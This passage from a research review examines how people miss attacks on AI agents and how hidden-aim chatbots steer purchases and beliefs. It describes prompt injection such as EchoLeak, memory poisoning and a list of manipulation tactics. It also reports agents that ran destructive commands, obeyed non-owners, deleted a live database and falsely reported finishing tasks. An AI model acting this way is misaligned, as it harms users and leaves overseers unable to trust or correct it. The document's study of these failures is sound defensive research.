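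Attitudes measured before the tasks avoid this problem, but the results conflict. In one analysis, people who noticed an attack had less initial trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). In another, people with low and high initial trust noticed at almost the same rate, 8.2% and 8.3%. The text and table also give different p-values for the habit of double-checking AI output, 0.045 and 0.054, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Of the factors measured beforehand, only past trouble with AI predicts noticing in both analyses. In the second, people who had met AI errors before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of the time, against 5.0% for those who had not.

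### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six habits of thought that let attacks through. In "task-focused tunneling", people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for anything else. In "partial verification", they check the first few items and trust the rest. "Utility override" means accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful, and "algorithmic adherence" means assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe. "Vigilance degradation" is the loss of care that follows good experiences. One teacher said they used to think AI needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine." "Transparency preference" means taking a warning as a sign that the system is well made.

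The researchers argue that these habits reinforce one another, with people discovering how useful the agent is, checking it less, and eventually deferring to it completely. The steps are believable, and the simple model of when a user stops checking predicts something similar. But the quotations come from different people in a single session, so they can't show anyone moving through the steps in that order.

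Li and colleagues also describe an "awareness-action gap". Participants rated the attack on the medical agent as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the question about seriousness in the sample questionnaire includes a description of what the attacker did. Participants may have called the attack serious after reading that description without having thought of the task as risky while they were doing it.

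### Whether warnings raise trust

Transparency preference implies that a warning can backfire on the people it fails to help. Li and colleagues report that participants who were given the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

That may well happen to some people, but it is hard to say how far the warnings were responsible. Trust might also rise because the agent seemed to do three jobs well, and only comparison with a group that got no warning could separate the two causes. If people filled in the questionnaires after each task, they had also read about the attacks before giving their final trust rating, and some may have rated the platform higher for being open about them.

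The ratings of how pleasant the session was offer some indirect support. In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the session 4.59 out of 5, against 3.96 for those who noticed it. In the disclaimer group, the gap was smaller (4.12 against 3.86) and could be due to chance. The highest ratings came from people who missed the attack despite the alert, which fits poorly with Li and colleagues' interpretation that the alert group's high ratings show users value a useful interruption.

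Of the participants who were given the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. The researchers therefore suggest using simulated attacks for training, like a flight simulator. However, participants stated this intention at the end of a session, and the researchers did not check whether their behaviour changed afterwards.

### Following advice they doubted

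Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) studied what people did, whereas HAT-Lab's main results concern what people noticed. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, they asked 15 Windows users, none of them security professionals, to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up at home with the help of a company chatbot. The five tasks were choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. Participants did the work on a real Windows system and believed they were testing the chatbot's usefulness.

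For the first three jobs, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. It recommended using passwords of three or four characters because long ones were supposedly out of date, and running several antivirus programs at once because one might catch what another missed. The order of the jobs varied, so each topic was among the last two for some people.

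Eight of the 15 people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also state that bad advice shaped 16 of the 30 jobs, but eight people following two pieces of advice and four following one would make 20. By either count, bad advice shaped more than half of the jobs.

Many participants had doubts about the harmful chatbot. The researchers classified trust for 28 jobs done with it, and participants distrusted it in 17 of them. One person with no experience of firewalls followed its instructions while having "little confidence in their correctness". Another complained that it gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. A third, who said they disliked AI, still opened two risky network ports on its advice.

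The participants' comments suggest several reasons for following the chatbot's advice. Some did not know what else to do and had no other source of help. One trusted the chatbot "because I was told to use it". Prior knowledge also mattered. Most participants rejected the advice to disable the screen lock because they could picture a stranger at an unlocked laptop. More accepted the antivirus advice because it matched the sensible-sounding idea that two defences are better than one. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a related result from an experiment with misleading explanations for wrong answers. Participants who relied on their own knowledge lowered their trust in wrong answers much more than those who relied on the explanation.

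People also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, even if they thought its advice was poor. One participant refused to disable the screen lock yet rated the chatbot higher than on the previous job, apparently because its directions to the settings page had worked. An attacker can easily supply accurate directions, since a compromised agent can describe where every setting is and mislead the user only about what to do with it.

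The setup pushed participants toward compliance. The written instructions for several tasks told them to act "based on the advice of the AI chatbot", a researcher was observing, and the laptop wasn't theirs. They had no internet access, so they could check the advice only against what they already knew. The study therefore shows how people act when checking advice is close to impossible. Some new employees are in roughly that position, but an accounts clerk with a vendor list has something to check against.

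### Planted flaws in code

In programming studies, researchers can check the finished code for the planted flaw rather than rely on participants' memories. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to write two short programs with ChatGPT, one to store comments from a website's visitors and one to encrypt text. For eight participants, the researchers had altered the account's settings so that ChatGPT produced insecure code. For the other 13, a malicious browser extension changed the code between copying and pasting.

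Seven of the eight and ten of the 13 submitted both planted flaws. Participants had unlimited time, but most spent only about half an hour on the coding. Just two of the 21 reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. Participants who had considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious missed fewer flaws, while those who had considered only that it might contain mistakes did about as badly as the rest. The link between suspecting malice and missing fewer flaws is only just statistically significant, the sample is small, and the researchers asked the question after the task. Still, the difference makes sense, because someone looking for mistakes runs the program to see whether it works, and this code worked. Dissanayake and colleagues saw people rely on similarly generic checks when no attacker was involved.

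Ryu and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the flaws might have appeared without an attack. An older experiment shows why a comparison group matters. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Ten used a compromised chat-style tool that wrote code on request, ten used a compromised tool that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool but could search the web. The table compares the chat-style group with the group that had no AI tool.

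| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Compromised chat-style tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 100% |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 80% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 20% | 70% |

For the database query, the attack did not change the share of insecure programs, because nine in ten developers made the same mistake unaided. A study that had not tested unaided developers would have attributed all the insecure queries to the attack. For the other three flaws, the attack raised the share of insecure programs by 50 to 69 percentage points.

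The line-completion tool did less harm. Most developers who had it began by searching the web, so they already had a working example when the tool made its suggestion. People using the chat-style tool mostly started from its answer. One of them avoided the tool for one task because using it earlier had stopped her thinking of other solutions, and her code for that task was secure. The model behind these tools is far weaker than current ones, but looking for an answer before consulting the tool may matter as much now as it did then. For example, a clerk who looks up an account number before asking the copilot can check the copilot's answer against it.

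Oh and colleagues also checked the expert finding from HAT-Lab. Twelve of their developers worked in cybersecurity, and eight of those had a compromised tool. None of the eight used a secure encryption key. With the chat-style tool, two of the four experts avoided the flawed system command, compared with one of the six other developers. With the line-completion tool, the experts did worse. Several already knew about these dangers but said they had focused on getting the program to run in time. Given such small groups, the results fit the view that expertise offers little protection under time pressure better than the view that it does harm.

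### From noticing to loss

The researchers compromised the agents and tools themselves, so these experiments provide evidence only on *B* and *P*, whether users believe a false reply and whether they act on it. Whether a user noticed something wrong is an imperfect measure of either. A HAT-Lab participant who saw nothing odd in the hiring agent's ranking could still have read the CVs and preferred someone else. In the email task, the private details had already leaked regardless of what the user believed, so noticing could only limit the damage.

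In the study by Ryu and colleagues, noticing something odd was only loosely connected to avoiding harm. Of the two participants who reported something odd, one remarked that the ChatGPT website did not seem to use a secure connection but still submitted vulnerable code. The other pasted something unexpected, assumed it was text left over from a previous participant, and submitted clean code without ever suspecting an attack.

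Submitted code and changed settings are better evidence of harm, but more has to happen before they cause a loss. In a company, a colleague may review the code or an automatic scan may flag it, and an attacker still has to find the flaw once the program is in use. The experiments included none of these checks. They also left out some conditions that would make people easier to deceive, such as months of good service from the same agent or a manager who expects them to use it.

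HAT-Lab's travel task is the only one in which the possible loss can be stated in dollars. A participant who believed the inflated fare and took the other ride would have overpaid by at most $10, in pretend money. Li and colleagues report how many people noticed the attack, but not how many booked the more expensive ride.

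## Experiments in which a chatbot pursues a hidden aim

Several research teams have given chatbots standing instructions to move users towards a product, a decision or a belief without revealing that aim. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of these chatbots or a different one, then compared the groups' outcomes. Users can't see who wrote the instructions, so the results are relevant whether the writer is a shop or an intruder. Like HAT-Lab, these experiments provide evidence on belief and action (*B* and *P*), but most of them also measure what people chose, which HAT-Lab mostly did not.

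### How far choices move

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 Chinese and English speakers three imaginary decisions each. About half the participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. Every decision had four options, one designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. A harmful product might be a likely scam, cost more than the stated budget, or tie the buyer to a subscription.

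Participants rated the options out of 10, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant. A second group had an assistant with a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for persuading the user to favor a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. A third group had an assistant with the same aim and a list of 11 manipulation tactics.

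| Change in the favourite option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional decisions: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional decisions: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional decisions. In both cases Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, was 0.68, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but those above match both the results text and the detailed tables.) Each person made three decisions, which are not independent, but the effect was also large in a statistical model that accounts for this.

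The researchers counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, even though it may have left the person no worse off. The drop in people moving to the best option, from 32% to 5% for purchases, doesn't have this problem. The purchase decisions were also hard even with the neutral assistant. About 52% of people preferred a harmful product after talking to it, including those who had favoured one throughout, compared with 85% after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim.

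In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book that they expected to receive. This made the choice more concrete than choosing a fitness tracker that nobody was going to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the 5,495 books in the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

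| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

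The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first had little effect: the rate for the search engine was not clearly above chance, and the rate for the chatbot that only showed them first was not clearly higher than the search engine's. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 points compared with only showing sponsored books first. Each chatbot group used five models from different companies, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

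*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then said which they would buy. The assistant favoured one novel for half the participants and the other for the rest. Switching which novel it favoured would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. Werner and colleagues assume that a neutral assistant would have produced a result midway between the two groups, in which case favouring a novel raised the share of participants who chose it by about 18 percentage points.

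Zac and Gal tested whether a chatbot could steer people's real purchases. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Participants used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. People with the steering version spent over €1 more on average than those using search, and the clothes had similar customer ratings. Some of that increase came from using a chatbot at all, since people with the ordinary chatbots also spent more than the search group, possibly because the chatbots favoured established brands. Zac and Gal say that the increase was largest with the steering version, but their account doesn't include the difference in spending between it and ordinary ChatGPT, which would isolate the effect of the hidden aim.

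It has proved harder to identify which people are easiest to steer. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 personal and situational factors, including age, personality and trust in AI, in each type of decision. One factor in each type reached the usual threshold for significance. People with lower self-esteem made harmful shifts more often in purchases, and people with a stronger sense of social obligation made them less often in emotional decisions. Testing that many factors would produce about one such result per type by chance, so these are at best leads for further research.

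### Noticing the push

In the book-choosing experiment, 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias. The share was 14.6% when the researchers had told the chatbot to hide its intent. People who noticed bias could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting. With the openly persuading chatbot, 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. The low detection scores therefore come mainly from people who suspected nothing.

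In the study by Werner and colleagues, many more people noticed (about 61%), and 96.3% of those identified the favoured novel. But the researchers had told participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so the only hidden part was which book it favoured. They also offered participants a bonus for correctly answering whether the assistant had tried to influence them, and a bias is easier to spot with only two books.

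Even so, the steering also influenced people who noticed it. It may have worked slightly better on those who didn't notice, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09). The researchers did not assign people to notice or miss the steering, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Poonsiriwong and colleagues likewise treat recognising manipulation and resisting it as separate outcomes. Someone can see that an assistant is promoting one novel and still find its description of that novel appealing, and if the two books are similar, they have little reason to refuse the one it recommends.

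Labels did not clearly help either. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored", the share choosing a promoted product fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true drop could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. The researchers tested the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, so the two groups could have differed slightly, which makes a small effect even harder to judge.

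Even with labels, the detection score reached only 35.1%. People may still have noticed the labels, because the survey asked whether they had perceived bias or promotional steering, and someone might see a labelled advertisement without considering the chatbot biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label but didn't take it into account when weighing the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies a sponsored book but doesn't reveal that the chatbot has played down the other four on the screen.

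The chatbot told to hide its intent was less persuasive than the openly labelled one, 40.7% against 55.5%. The researchers ran these two groups in the same round, which makes this comparison more reliable. To avoid notice, the models toned down their sales pitch. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer for the chatbot without that instruction. Covert steering still beat placement alone by 14 points, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months may have to accept less influence in each conversation.

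Sabour and colleagues coded participants' open comments for signs that they suspected a hidden motive. When the assistant had a hidden aim but no list of tactics, 13.2% of those making purchases and 8.1% of those making emotional decisions mentioned some such suspicion. These rates probably understate suspicion, because the researchers didn't ask about it directly and people don't always volunteer their doubts. Most people also called the assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had a hidden aim but no list of tactics.

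### Belief, choice and disclosure

Some hidden aims concern opinions rather than products. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK each picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the discussion, they rated their agreement with a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

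Shen and colleagues, who call their framework PUPPET, randomly assigned people to six versions of a chatbot. Two were neutral, two had a harmful hidden aim and two had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. One version in each pair used a profile of the participant, with details such as age, personality and values. The aims fell into five areas: making users dependent on the chatbot, putting productivity ahead of wellbeing, extracting data, selling things and shaping what people believe about an issue.

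Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, and by 15.8 in a repeat with 115 people and a Gemini model. These averages count the size of each person's change regardless of direction and include people who talked to the neutral chatbots, so they don't measure the effect of manipulation. If one person's rating rises by 15 points and another's falls by 15, the average is 15 even though the group as a whole hasn't moved. When direction is included, the median change was close to zero.

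People with a harmful-aim chatbot had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief (an odds ratio of 2.01), which is a better sign of steering. Doubling the odds would raise a 40% chance to about 57%, not 80%. Shen and colleagues report this result mainly as evidence that the chatbots followed their instructions. They don't give the average change for each of the six versions, so it's unclear how many points a harmful aim added or whether a personal profile made it more effective.

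A belief rating can pick up small changes, but these may not lead to harm. For example, a person can become ten points keener on risky investments without investing anything. A choice is more direct evidence of harm, and is easier to interpret when researchers know which option serves the hidden aim, but it can miss influence too weak to change the person's decision. Sabour and colleagues used both measures, treating each person's highest-rated option as their likely choice.

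Disclosing information to a chatbot can harm a person even if it doesn't change their mind or lead to any later decision. If a chatbot draws out someone's salary or a medical diagnosis, the harm can be complete as soon as they type the answer. Helpful assistants also normally ask questions, so a question that serves a hidden aim may look just like one that serves the user.

None of these experiments measured how much private information people disclosed. PUPPET included data extraction among its hidden aims, but its outcome measure was a belief rating. Someone who asked whether companies can be trusted with their data, for example, rated their agreement with the statement that companies generally act in users' best interests. Agreeing might make a person more willing to share information, but a sceptic could still type in their date of birth when a chatbot gives a sensible reason for asking.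 A direct test would count the private details that people reveal to a chatbot with a hidden aim and to a neutral one. It would also need to separate the details each task requires from those it doesn't, because people may volunteer a good deal to a neutral assistant too.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also distinguishes efficacy, which concerns outcomes such as changes in people's beliefs or behaviour, from propensity, which concerns the process, including whether the model uses manipulative methods. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the US, UK and India, and some decisions had real stakes. The researchers also examined whether particular manipulative cues were associated with changes in participants' beliefs or behaviour.

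The distinction between propensity and efficacy matters because a model could use manipulative language often but without effect, or rarely but very effectively. In the invoice fraud, propensity affects *R*, the chance that the agent gives a manipulated reply, while efficacy is closer to *B* and *P*. The experiments by Sabour, Salvi and Werner measure efficacy when a model is instructed to steer people, so they can't show how often a deployed assistant would do so without such instructions.

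### Whether named tactics add anything

PUPPET includes a list of 17 tactics in three families:

| Family | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Emotional | Fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity, gaslighting (making users doubt their own perceptions) |
| Attention and processing | Defaults, framing as a gain or loss, scarcity, asking for a small commitment first |
| Social | Threats to status, authority, popularity, group loyalty, association with admired people |

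At each turn, each chatbot with a hidden aim received three tactics from the list, one from each family, and could use one or none. All four versions with a hidden aim received tactics, so the experiment can't show whether the list made the chatbots more effective.

Sabour and colleagues made that comparison and found almost no difference in choices. Adding the tactics changed the share of harmful shifts by less than two points in both kinds of decision. The tactics seemed to have a slightly stronger effect on ratings in purchases and a slightly weaker one in emotional decisions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out that the tactics work modestly well. With 114 purchase decisions in each of the two groups, the true effect could be a rise of around ten points in the share of harmful shifts, or a fall of more than ten.

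Even the assistant without the list was told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little for a model already told to exploit weaknesses. It did not test how a model would behave with only a commercial preference and no guidance on how to pursue it.

The book-choosing experiment offers some evidence of which strategies models use by themselves. Salvi and colleagues classified the strategies in the transcripts. When the persuading chatbot wasn't told to hide its intent, it almost always praised sponsored books glowingly and only rarely made up false claims. Choosing a sponsored book was most closely linked to the chatbot adding caveats and warnings to the other books, then to describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way, and then to tailoring the pitch to the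 reader. The models chose when to use each strategy, so these links may partly reflect differences between conversations. For example, a reader who already liked the sponsored book might have prompted more enthusiasm.

Playing down alternatives is hard to recognise in a single reply because a deliberately dull description of a good book looks like any other dull description, whereas guilt and urgency show in the wording. Shen and colleagues found a related problem when they applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to their 1,035 conversations. A yes-or-no check for unethical persuasion strategies had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the belief change. A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a correlation of 0.14, which explains only about 2% of the variation.

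Naming tactics may even make a chatbot's influence easier to notice. In the purchases, 11 of the 38 people with the tactics version mentioned signs of influence, compared with five of the 38 with the plain hidden aim. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the trade-off in the book experiment, where a stronger pitch was easier to notice. If the basic result holds, an attacker doesn't need to know any psychology to steer people. A one-line goal may be enough, because the model already learned many sales techniques in training.

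### Manipulation or salesmanship

A shop assistant who talks up the more expensive coat is also pursuing an aim that may not suit the customer. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that manipulation and persuasion overlap and often appear together in real conversations. Werner and colleagues told their assistant to stress the favoured novel's strengths and play down its weaknesses, but not to lie. Much of what it said about the book was therefore presumably both true and relevant.

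Two trained raters independently scored 17 of Shen and colleagues' conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale, and gave the same score in only 35.3% of them. When they scored how far the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive, they agreed on 76.5%. Seeing that a chatbot is pushing something is evidently easier than deciding whether the push is manipulative. The versions with aims meant to benefit the user make that decision harder still, because they had the same tactics and the same orders to hide their purpose as the harmful versions. Under a definition based on concealment, they were manipulative even when their advice was good.

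Salvi and colleagues came close to testing whether the advice still persuaded people once they knew who had influenced it. Participants chose a book and could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship and let them decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, which was roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only placed sponsored books first, and did not clearly change in the search group.

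Most people therefore stood by their decision. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of real conviction, and point out that before the reveal, people in all five groups kept their books at similar rates. But only 30% to 39% kept them, so most participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2. People who valued the books so little were probably easy to steer from one to another. The second decision also offered only the book or the dollar. A better test would have let people return to the catalogue, with the sponsored titles marked, and choose again.

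The lack of a difference in keeping rates suggests that the chatbot did not push people into books they clearly disliked, since more of them should then have taken the money. The chatbots did not produce better matches either. People who used them were happier with the experience than those who used search, but no more confident that the book suited them. The steering benefited the seller without measurable harm to the reader, at least when only the price of a paperback was at stake. The harm was easier to see in Zac and Gal's study, because participants spent more of the money they could have kept and got clothes with similar ratings.

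Researchers would need to give two groups the same arguments and tell only one group about the aim to measure how much concealment contributes. The test of the labelled chatbot comes closest to this, and it suggests that concealment may contribute fairly little, because more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even after a warning. Much of the influence in this setting seems to come from one-sided presentation. That could still be manipulation, since users know that a product is sponsored but not what the chatbot has left out about the other products.

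### Stakes, payment and time

The settings probably exaggerated the effect in some ways. Sabour and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose from a bad fitness tracker, and small rewards and feedback made people more discerning in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A real shopper can close the window, but Werner and colleagues did not let anyone skip the ten-minute chat, and Sabour and colleagues paid a bonus partly for good-quality dialogue. Participants also had difficulty checking what they were told, because Salvi and colleagues asked them not to look up the books elsewhere and Sabour and colleagues used unbranded products with no outside reviews.

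Other design choices probably made the effect smaller. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, but a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with current physical or mental illnesses, who might have been more vulnerable. Shen and colleagues avoided severe harms. Each participant also used the chatbot for only one session, whereas months of good service can lead users to stop checking an agent's work. Repeated use could also make people warier, so a longer study might find a larger or smaller effect.

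It is also unclear how long the influence lasts. Shen and colleagues took the second belief rating straight after the conversation, and Sabour and colleagues did the same with their ratings. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks in the UK advice trial, but their chatbot gave sincere advice. A delay is hard to arrange ethically when the chatbot's aim is harmful, because researchers have to tell participants about the deception and usually do so before the participants leave. After that, researchers can't observe whether an uncorrected belief would have lasted a month.

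## Attacks, incidents and usage records from deployed products

Records from deployed products cover conditions that experiments leave out, such as months of use, real money, attackers who choose when to act, and users who have no researcher to explain the deception afterwards. The records are of three kinds. Demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product themselves, show what an attacker could do. Reports of attacks in use show that someone has tried an attack on real people. Usage data show how people treat their agents from day to day, usually with no attacker present.

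In the terms of the invoice fraud example, a demonstration shows that *R*, the chance that the agent gives the attacker's reply, is above zero in at least one setting. Reports of real-world attacks give some idea of *I*, the chance that hostile material reaches the agent. Usage data give some indication of whether people would believe the agent and act on its answer. None of the cases below includes all four stages and ends in a documented loss.

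### What researchers have demonstrated

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends a company an email with instructions buried in the thread. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot instead uses the employee's permissions to collect earlier messages and attachments and send them outside the company. The employee never has to click on anything. Sotiropoulos describes no particular victim, so the example shows only what the flaw allowed. He recommends narrower permissions and closer monitoring.

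Nobody has to believe anything for this attack to work, so the belief and payment stages drop out.

Sotiropoulos's example of Google's Gemini assistant comes closer to manipulation. An attacker gets misleading text into Gemini's long-term memory, and Gemini gives wrong answers based on it weeks later. By then, the user is unlikely to connect the wrong answers with something Gemini read earlier.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with much wider powers. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with six agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and tools. Each had an email account, a lasting memory, a chat channel and control of its own isolated virtual computer. Each also had an owner, the person with authority over it.

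The team described 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without firmly checking that the information was gone.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. For example, an agent might report deleting confidential information that is still accessible. Such false reports can occur without an attack, but they would help an attacker because an owner who thinks a leaked file is gone won't look for it.

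The researchers set out to find failures and made failure easy by placing no restrictions on the agents' tools and giving some agents full administrator rights. Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which agents resisted, including one that refused to help fake the sender of an email. Because the team chose which cases to write up, the 11 failures in 16 cases can't be read as an attack success rate. One counterexample is often enough to show that a system is vulnerable, as they point out, but it doesn't show how vulnerable an ordinary user is.

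### An accident and an attack in use

In a documented incident that no attacker caused, Replit's coding agent carried out a maintenance task that nobody had given it and deleted a live database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent's later replies were misleading and did not report the deletion.

There is plenty of evidence that companies have tried to plant product preferences in AI assistants' memory, but no evidence that this has caused harm. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts intended to influence what an assistant would remember. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

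Many of the links sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The user got a useful summary. Anyone who read the whole request could have found the extra instruction, but people use such buttons to save time reading.

Every company involved was a real business, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or financial sites. Most were instructions to treat the company as an authority, and the most aggressive ones put a full sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Free tools made the method easy to copy, and their makers advertised it as a new kind of search-engine marketing.

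Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented example in which a finance chief clicks one of these buttons and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier, and the company commits millions. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", but its researchers observed only companies trying to plant recommendations. They don't report any resulting purchases or losses, or say how many people clicked.

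It is also unclear how often the planting worked. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft doesn't attribute this to any single change, but Copilot now filters known attack patterns and lets users view and delete what it has stored about them.

Even a successfully planted note might have only a modest effect. In the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues, favourable placement had far less effect than an instruction to persuade. A stored note that a company is a "trusted source" seems closer to favourable placement, while a stored sales pitch is closer to persuasion. Nobody has measured how either kind of note affects people's real decisions, and a note that lasts for months could affect many of them.

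A preference that a company plants in an assistant can also help unrelated attackers. Many of these companies' sites have comments or forums. Microsoft warns that if an assistant treats the whole site as authoritative, it may give extra weight to a hostile comment that a stranger left there.

Microsoft advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. The references are more useful than the reasons, because the user can open them, while a compromised assistant can give reasons that omit the note planted in its memory. Looking through the assistant's stored memories is a better check, because the note should be there in plain words.

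### How often people approve what an agent asks

Usage data come mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concern Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

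A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Security depends on how often people approve the harmful ones, and measuring that from ordinary usage data requires someone to judge whether each request was harmful.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage.

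| What the person had to approve | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Individual actions, ordinary use | 97% |
| A plan for the work, ordinary use | 61% |
| A clearly dangerous command, all testers | 86.4% |
| The same, early in the session | about 83% |
| The same, after 50 or more requests | about 95% |

Only 143 testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, which fits the loss of care that HAT-Lab participants described. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session, so the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have included a larger share of people who click quickly.

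The testers probably had less reason to be careful than ordinary developers, because the code and the computer weren't theirs. But the command was obviously dangerous and came with no false reassurance. An attacker who also controlled the agent's explanation would presumably get at least as many approvals. The experiment is therefore better evidence of reviewer fatigue than of ASI09.

People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which shows that they read plans. But someone can reject a plan because they would rather build the feature another way, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that people would spot a dangerous step.

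The 97% approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped seeing the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The remaining requests probably come from more cautious users or involve less routine commands, yet people still approve nearly all of them.

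Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the alternative to its own feature look bad. Gomes and McPeak, writing about the rival coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests, but they have the same commercial interest in promoting automation.

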